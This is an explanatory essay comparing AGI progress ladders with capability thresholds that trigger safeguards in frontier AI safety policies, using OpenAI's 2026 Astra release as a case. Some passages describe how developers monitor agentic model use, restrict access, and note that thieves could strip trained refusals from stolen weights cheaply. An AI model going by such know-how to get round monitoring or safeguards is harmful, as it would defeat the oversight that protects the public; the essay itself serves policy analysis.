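# Scales that describe progress toward AGI and thresholds that trigger AI safeguards: how to design each

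## What the two kinds of scale are for

Scales for artificial intelligence (AI) have two uses. A *capability ladder* is an ordered set of levels, or *rungs*, that describe how capable AI is in general. It does not require anyone to act. A *safeguard trigger* is a stated level of capability at which a developer must assess a model more closely, protect it, delay it or stop work on it. The two are easy to confuse because both usually come as short lists of numbered or named levels.

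*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for describing progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. To reach the level called Competent AGI, a system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging. Readers could learn from this rating roughly where the technology stood, but it did not require OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to do anything.

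OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds that trigger safeguards, and the company acted on one of them in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an autonomous agent. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the threshold, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

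OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Under OpenAI's own framework, the Critical designation required the company to have safeguards in place during development and before release. Brockman's remark created no duty under the framework, which attaches none to AGI.

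### Origins in 2023

Both kinds of scale date from the last four months of 2023. On September 19, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels, from ASL-1 upward, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic (2023) cited as a precedent the US government's biosafety levels, which govern how laboratories handle dangerous biological materials. ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, helped with the policy. A few days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals published its own outline of what such a policy should contain.

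Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, followed in November. They took as their precedent the standard levels of driving automation, which they credited with making discussion of self-driving cars clearer. On December 18 OpenAI published the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, with four categories of risk, each rated on a scale from Low to Critical. The Federation of American Scientists found that the framework had a similar structure to the ARC Evals outline but used new terms.

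The two kinds of scale follow different precedents, which reflect their different purposes. Safeguard thresholds follow biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions, while scales of progress toward AGI follow levels of driving automation, which describe a car. In its policy, Anthropic (2023) used "ASL-3" primarily for a set of safety measures, and only colloquially for a model that needs them.

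Other companies soon wrote documents like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These go by many names, but all are *frontier safety policies*, meaning published documents in which a developer sets safeguard triggers and the responses to them. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. Google DeepMind keeps its ladder and its frontier safety policy in separate documents.

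### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much a system must be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The term *frontier model* is easier to define. It means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

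To set a trigger, a developer starts with a *threat model*, which describes how a model's capability could lead to a specific serious harm. In a common example, someone with basic scientific training but no weapons expertise follows a model's advice and produces a biological weapon. The developer then asks how good the advice would have to be to raise that person's chances substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allow. That level of capability becomes the trigger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows the same order and calls such levels "decision relevant" because a developer whose model reaches one needs additional protections to hold or release the model safely.

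Next the developer has to run a *capability evaluation*, a test or study of what a model can do. It may be a set of multiple-choice questions that takes an afternoon, or a controlled trial that compares people working with the model to a similar group working without it. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools, computing power or further training to draw out the model's full ability. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will fail a test of pathogen knowledge even if it has the knowledge. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned evaluators about such false negatives.

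If the evaluation puts the model at or near the trigger, the developer applies *safeguards*, measures that reduce the risk. Some govern use, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Others protect the *model weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without the developer's filters. Refusals trained into the model would offer little protection, since Anthropic judged that a thief could almost certainly remove them with further training, at less than 1% of the original training cost. The weights therefore need protection from the moment they exist, even before people can use the model and filters start to matter.

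### What a ladder has to do

People use a progress scale to discuss how far AI has advanced toward AGI. Morris and colleagues wanted theirs to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Late agreement on a system's level does little harm for that purpose, but people do have to agree eventually. Once people have worked with a system for a year or two, outsiders should be able to say which level it had reached at launch, even if they argued about it then.

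Without this, whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when anyone can declare that it has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats that control as a form of power. Such a declaration can change company valuations and speed up or delay regulation. Brockman's briefing was a mild case. Brockman announced an era but left listeners to decide how to test the claim, and it is hard to think of a later observation that would show the announcement was wrong.

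A progress scale must also be easy to communicate. A legislator or a journalist can repeat "as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks" without a technical appendix. But a single overall level hides differences between tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they asked that each model's documentation describe its mix of levels.

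Finally, to measure progress, a scale's levels have to be comparable across systems and across years. Human performance is a fairly steady standard, because skilled adults change much more slowly than AI models do. But Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the standard rises as AI improves.

Safety levels do not need this constancy. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI, so a model that at first required ASL-3 protection might later drop to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved, even though its capabilities had not changed. Such a drop would be a defect in a scale of progress, but it is reasonable for a safeguard trigger because the need for protection has fallen.

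### What a trigger has to do

A trigger must fire before a model reaches the dangerous level. Otherwise, the developer will already hold weights worth stealing and may not yet be able to protect them. Anthropic therefore set its 2023 evaluations to fire somewhat below the level that worried it, and committed to repeating them regularly during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its risk categories as "tripwires" and paired them with forecasts of how each risk would develop, so that safety and security work could start before it was needed.

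A threshold that triggers safeguards must also work when measurements are uncertain. In the February 2026 post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company put the safeguards in place anyway, as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.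 These companies' triggers would probably not have fired if they had required proof of danger.

A trigger must also name the required action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that under a capability threshold, a risky activity may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. A level with no action attached sets no such condition. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and develop further only those that scored High or below. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. This is why the mere possibility that Astra was Critical changed work inside OpenAI almost a month before the model's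 release.

### How the designs differ

The two sets of requirements lead to different answers for most design choices. In the table, a *false alarm* means acting when a model has not reached the dangerous level, and a *miss* means failing to act when it has.

| Design choice | Capability ladder | Safeguard trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How capable is this system in general, compared with people and with other systems? | Could this model add substantially to the risk of a specific serious harm, so that its developer must act? |
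| Evidence standard | Demonstrated performance on most of a wide range of tasks | Inability to rule the dangerous capability out |
| Timing | After the fact, once evidence has accumulated | Before the dangerous level, with time left to install safeguards |
| Breadth | Cognitive tasks in general | One domain at a time, such as biology or cybersecurity |
| Number of levels | Enough to show progress; Morris and colleagues use six, counting "No AI" | One for each distinct response; OpenAI uses two |
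| Cost of error | Public confusion, and plans built on a wrong picture of progress | For a false alarm, delay and lost benefits; for a miss, possibly a catastrophe |

The evidence standards differ most visibly when a test result is poor or missing. Morris and colleagues would deny a system a level as soon as someone identified tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, so doubt keeps the system at a lower level. With a trigger, a failed test may only mean that the evaluators did not draw out what the model can do, and a developer who remains in doubt is supposed to proceed as though the model had the capability. The same thin evidence about a model could therefore justify both withholding a higher level on a progress scale and applying a higher level of safeguards.

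Breadth matters because capabilities do not all develop at the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined, and gives this as the reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tied their protections to particular capabilities instead of general intelligence. Under an explicit rule in OpenAI's first framework, a rise in any one category was enough to trigger its procedures, regardless of the others. A ladder reports roughly an average across domains, which could stay low while a model became dangerous in one of them.

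## Defining the levels of a capability ladder

Before anyone can place a system on a capability ladder, the designer has to choose which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, what score earns each rung, and how to combine scores when a system does well at some tasks and badly at others. The combined result can be something like an average, but it doesn't have to be. Levels of AGI is fairly definite about the people and the scores but leaves the task list and the combining rule largely open. Different choices about these can move a system up or down by a whole rung.

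### Levels of AGI in detail

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI, ranging from the Turing Test to the one in OpenAI's charter. The first is to judge capabilities, not processes, so a system can qualify without thinking like a person or being conscious. The second is to require both generality and performance. Morris and colleagues argued that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough. They were replying to two researchers who had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss such a wide range of topics.

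Under the third principle, physical tasks are optional but metacognitive ones are essential, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The fourth is to judge potential, not deployment, so a system that could replace workers qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the workplace. The fifth, "ecological validity", is to use test tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even when those are harder to score automatically. The sixth is to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, which is the reason for having levels.

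The resulting scale has two axes. Performance (depth) measures how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality (breadth) has only two values, narrow and general. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues (2023), who described their placement as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
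| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
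| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The two-valued breadth axis has drawn criticism. A system that has mastered half of all cognitive tasks is neither narrow nor general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five levels instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, explains that these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

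Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because a system's capability does not determine how much people should let it do. At autonomy level 0, a person works without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when someone calls on it, for example to summarize documents. At level 3, it collaborates with a person as an equal. At level 4, it leads while the person guides it or gives feedback. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy workable, and Morris and colleagues expected collaboration to become likely with Competent AGI and full autonomy with Exceptional AGI or above. People may still choose less autonomy. Someone teaching a new driver, for example, may want a car with no automation.

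Level 5 autonomy also requires more than the everyday word "agent" suggests. The system must act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. A model that works as an agent while its developer monitors every use, as Astra did inside OpenAI, has not been shown to meet these requirements.

### Which tasks count

Morris and colleagues wanted a broad suite of tasks covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning new skills, but they did not list the tasks. They also wanted a "living" benchmark, with a procedure for adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do.

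OpenAI defined each level of its ladder by a kind of work, also without a task list. In July 2024 its executives showed employees five levels: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. An Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and an Organization can do the work of an entire organization. The executives said OpenAI was on the first level and close to the second, and the company considered the ladder a work in progress.

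The stages are easy to picture and repeat, which is an advantage for any ladder, but they are much harder to apply. NDTV described the fourth stage as AI that can come up with new innovations, while Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described it as AI that can aid in invention. A program that helps a human inventor would meet Axios' looser definition but not NDTV's. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the tiers could give an appearance of systematic, metrics-based progress toward AGI.

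The stages may not arrive in order. Many people can work for days without supervision but could not solve a doctoral student's problems, and the same might be true of an AI system. Morris and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping autonomy off the main scale. Their performance levels cannot arrive out of order on any one task, because a system at the 90th percentile is also past the 50th.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The ten domains are each worth 10% of the total: mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing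 long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. They deliberately left out physical skills and specialized job skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not state whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Morris. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

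Both lists have ten entries and draw on research on human cognition, but different systems would score well on them. Mathematics counts for a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but is not a separate faculty in the DeepMind list by Burnell and colleagues. Social cognition is a faculty on the DeepMind list, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Long-term memory takes up two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, while the DeepMind list puts all memory in one faculty, so a system that cannot store new memories would lose more on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Psychology can narrow the choice of domains, but a designer still has to decide how much weight to give each ability.

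### Which people set the standard

For each task, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a broader, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school degree). They wanted to capture both the full range of human ability and the knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling.

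The choice of comparison group can change a model's rating by a whole level. Suppose that one adult in five can program, and that every programmer outscores every non-programmer on a coding test. The median programmer is then at the 90th percentile of all adults, ahead of the 80% who cannot program and half of the 20% who can. With the same cut-offs, a model that matches this person is Competent when compared with skilled adults but Expert when compared with all adults. If a ladder's comparison group changed between editions, a model could therefore move up a level without improving.

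*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the "well-educated adult" as a precisely specified standard, which seems generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every tested area, not merely someone with a college degree. Few graduates would combine a top mark in science with a good ear for rhythm and quick reactions, so the standard is closer to an ideal than to a group of people a tester could recruit.

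*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) describes the problems with recruiting a group that is too broad or too narrow. Testers may struggle to find questions that most members of a broad group can answer, if only because the members speak different first languages, while in a narrow group, questions that depend on obscure cultural knowledge will look fair. As a compromise, the protocol proposes recruiting adults who share a first language. Testers also have to give people and AI systems the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical instructions and the same tools, since a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet.

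### What score earns a rung

Hendrycks and colleagues use pass marks rather than percentile cut-offs, which rank a system among people. To earn the 2% available for common sense, a model must score above 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment, with no partial credit. To earn the 2% for science, it must be proficient in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology. The top mark on the relevant US Advanced Placement exams is enough, provided the model has not memorized the answers. That mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher.

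Hendrycks and colleagues added up such passes to give GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, a score of 57%, where 100% signifies AGI. With pass marks, testers don't need to recruit a new human sample for every task. However, a model that barely passes gets the same credit as one that far outperforms any person. The method can therefore measure a system's progress toward one endpoint, but it cannot distinguish a Competent system from an Expert one.

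### Combining uneven scores

A hypothetical model scores at these percentiles of skilled adults in ten domains: 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 85, 70, 55, 40 and 20. The table applies the Levels of AGI cut-offs to these scores under different rules for combining them.

| Rule | Result | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest domain decides | 20 | Emerging |
| At least 90% of domains must reach the cut-off | 8 of 10 reach the 50th percentile | Emerging |
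| Harmonic mean | 58.2 | Competent |
| Geometric mean | 67.7 | Competent |
| Ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 74.5 | Competent |
| Median | 87.5 | Competent |
| More than half of domains must reach the cut-off | 8 of 10 reach the 50th percentile, 5 of 10 the 90th | Competent |
| At least half of domains must reach the cut-off | 5 of 10 reach the 90th percentile | Expert |

The same ten scores can earn three different rungs, depending on the share of tasks required. The imaginary model is Expert if the rule reads "at least half" but only Competent if it reads "more than half". Levels of AGI does not settle which share to use. It requires a given performance on "most" cognitive tasks and accepts a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, which would make the model Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues also expect the required share to be a very high percentage, though probably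 not 100%, and leave the figure to later research. By that standard, the model may well be Emerging.

The rule also determines which improvements move a model up a rung. If the model's score of 85 rises to 90, its median reaches 90 and more than half its domains reach the Expert cut-off, so it gains a rung under both rules while its weakest domain stays at 20. If its developer instead raises the weakest domain from 20 to 49, the model gains no rung under any rule in the table, even though this is a much larger improvement for anyone who needs that ability.

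Averaging percentiles is also flawed because equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 94th to the 99th percentile takes about six times as large an improvement as moving from the 50th to the 55th, but an average treats the two as the same. Counting the domains in which a system reaches a cut-off percentile avoids this problem because it uses only how people rank within each domain.

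The harmonic and geometric means in the table belong to a family that Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to make averages stricter. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the family is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, in which strong domains fully make up for weak ones. As p falls, weak domains pull the result down further. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, gives the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 58% on the ordinary mean (Fourati's figure), and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

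The fall is so steep because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one-thousandth instead would roughly double that figure without any change in GPT-5. In support of the measure, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But there is no particular reason to expect percentages from two unrelated scales to match. The imaginary model has no score near zero, and Fourati's measure gives it about 67, so it remains Competent.

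*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter scheme that takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, and sets a separate threshold for every family at every level. Strong results therefore cannot make up for weak ones, and the designer can require more of one ability than another. However, adding a test to a family can lower a system's score but never raise it, so more thorough testers will tend to report lower capability. A rule based on the weakest domain also conceals progress in the others.

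Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, leaving it unable to retain what it learned from one day to the next. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total. Burnell and colleagues plot each system's percentile in all ten faculties and don't assign an overall level. They expect a system that falls below the human median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations.

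A profile of scores across all ten domains is more informative than a single level, but few people will repeat ten numbers. For a ladder meant to communicate progress, the most defensible design is to require a fixed share of domains for each level, announced before anyone tests a system, and to publish the weakest domain's score beside the level. The imaginary model would then be "Competent in 8 of 10 domains, lowest 20th percentile", which is short enough for a headline.

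### Best performance or consistent performance

Each of those ten percentiles depends on an earlier choice about whether to credit a model with what it can do at its best or with what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues gave them repeatedly to 18 models.

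The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in four was enough, but they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest scoring ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

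These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so they selected for questions that models answer inconsistently. The problem for a ladder remains, because the same model looks perfect or clearly imperfect on the same questions depending on the scoring.

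Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without a mistake 89% of the time and twenty steps only 54% of the time. Someone who reads that a system is "as good as the median skilled adult" will expect to rely on it, so a ladder should normally rate systems by what they can do consistently. People are inconsistent too, so a fair test gives people and models the same number of tries and scores them the same way. For a safeguard trigger, a system's best performance often matters more, because an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

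Even with lenient scoring, models can miss many questions that people can solve. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each checked to make sure people can solve it. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them when given three tries per question.

### Whether percentile rungs are measurable

In principle, anyone can check a percentile by giving the same test to the system and a sample of skilled adults, then counting how many people the system beats. The first difficulty is deciding who counts as skilled. Literacy and fluency may be enough for English writing, but in chess, "skilled adults" could mean everyone who knows the rules or only tournament players. The median player in the first group would lose to almost anyone in the second. Levels of AGI does not specify how much skill is required, so an evaluator could choose the group that produces the result they want.

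Sample size is the next problem, especially for the upper levels. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions that require only high-school knowledge, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. A random sample of nine has a 39% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of the population, so it could not reliably locate the Expert cut-off. Even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top hundredth, where Exceptional begins. No sample can establish that a system outperforms everyone, as the Superhuman level requires. Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile because it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample.

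Tests also saturate, meaning scores bunch up near the maximum. Suppose 40% of skilled adults answer every question on a test correctly. A model with a perfect score has then beaten 60% of them and tied with the rest. The test can show that the model is Competent, but not whether it is Expert, Exceptional or Superhuman. SimpleBench once reported that people outscored every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that statement has since been crossed out. Harder questions delay saturation, but eventually no person can answer them, and there is no human distribution left to rank the model in. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test that uses language models as its reference instead. Such a test could keep separating stronger systems from weaker ones, but its scores would no longer be human percentiles.

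Percentile rungs can be measured for a single, well-defined skill, given a large sample and a test hard enough to separate the best people. The evidence for an overall rung is much weaker. Burnell and colleagues judged in March 2026 that existing benchmarks could not reliably evaluate the cognitive abilities of AI, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were also public, so models might have seen the answers in training. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to get the missing tests built.

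## Deciding when a milestone has been reached

Even a scale with well-defined levels needs someone to decide when a system has reached one. Whoever decides needs evidence, time to gather it and a rule for settling disagreements. The verdict may come from the developer, a test score, a panel of experts, or rules that a forecasting site wrote years earlier. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case for comparing these methods, because within about a week people had judged the model in several ways and reached different answers.

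### Who decides, and on what evidence

The quickest way to decide whether a milestone has been reached is to let the developer declare it. The developer may well know more than its critics, because it has used the model for months before most outsiders can. But it also profits from a positive verdict and can announce one without anyone else's agreement. Outsiders can check the declaration only if the developer publishes its definition of the milestone and its evidence.

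A scored test replaces the developer's judgment with a number, but someone still has to choose the test conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. If a ladder had set its pass mark at 85%, Astra would have passed only with the harness that used OpenAI's features.

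A panel of judges can weigh evidence that no single test covers. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by that date, and agreed to let a panel decide the outcome. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds. Brundage would therefore give less than Marcus on average only if the chance of success is above about 91%.

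Panels work best when their members make independent mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of seven about 97%. If they all rely on the same misleading test, adding more judges helps very little. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, which requires the judges to share a definition.

### A forecasting question with detailed rules

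Forecasting sites have to write down in advance what will settle a question, because they score people on the result. One of the most detailed examples for AGI is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A market of the same name on Manifold, a prediction-market site, reprints the rules. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
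- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Any of three events can settle the question: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. Even these rules allow the decision to rest on a developer's word or on a small panel that is not fully independent, although a developer would have to vouch for all four abilities, including the model car.

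The rules also separate the date of the verdict from the date of the milestone. If a committee ruled in 2028 that a system publicly described in 2026 had met the criteria, the answer to the question would be the 2026 date. A ladder should do the same, so that judges can take their time without making the milestone look later than it was.

In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus question was still open. The median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was November 8, 2030, and together they put a 50% chance on a date between March 2028 and October 2036. An earlier median, from about 1,700 forecasters, was July 2032. The median for a companion question about "weakly general" AI was September 3, 2027.

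Precise criteria can still miss what people mean by AGI. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that resolves the Metaculus question. The market had only seven traders, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because a system could pass all four of the question's tests and still be unable to learn a new job.

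Vague criteria can also lead people to reject the rule for deciding whether a milestone has been reached. Manifold's prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to be settled by what "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to accept this rule, objecting that it did not define the standard and that the experts would be biased.

### The dispute of September 2026

At the launch briefing on September 3, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. Fried reported that he added, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI,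 Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, pointed out that Brockman was making a historical claim and had not said that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. The difference matters for a ladder because evaluators can check a measurement now but must wait to check a prediction about future opinion.

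Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much less cautious, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that Nvidia had supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account had not used the term AGI at the launch. Nvidia's financial interest does not make Huang's claim wrong, but he gave no definition that readers could use to check it.

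Huang had also changed his position during the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). "I think it's now," Huang answered, adding that the company would not have to keep its value forever. On an earnings call in August, he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

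Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, quotes this reply but reaches the opposite verdict. It judges that Astra met criteria for "competent AGI" that Forrester had published in August 2025.

Other experts sided with Marcus or declined to judge. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking score, had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect result would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. On September 10, AGI Society's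 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold.

Even within OpenAI, leaders disagreed about whether the question was worth asking. Shortly before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but conceded that it was "sort of" here. Walsh accepted Altman's description but suggested that the label still mattered to OpenAI because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

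### Disagreement about facts and about definitions

The participants mostly accepted the published test results. They differed much more over the standard that Astra had to meet.

| Who | Standard applied | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | None given | AGI has arrived |
| Brockman | None given | Personally thinks so, but leaves others to decide |
| Forrester | Effective in a specific domain, under close supervision, on tasks lasting days | AGI, but barely competent |
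| ARC Prize | Able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Real progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Basil Halperin, an economist | As versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult | Not AGI |
| Walsh | Matches all human cognitive capabilities | Very doubtful |
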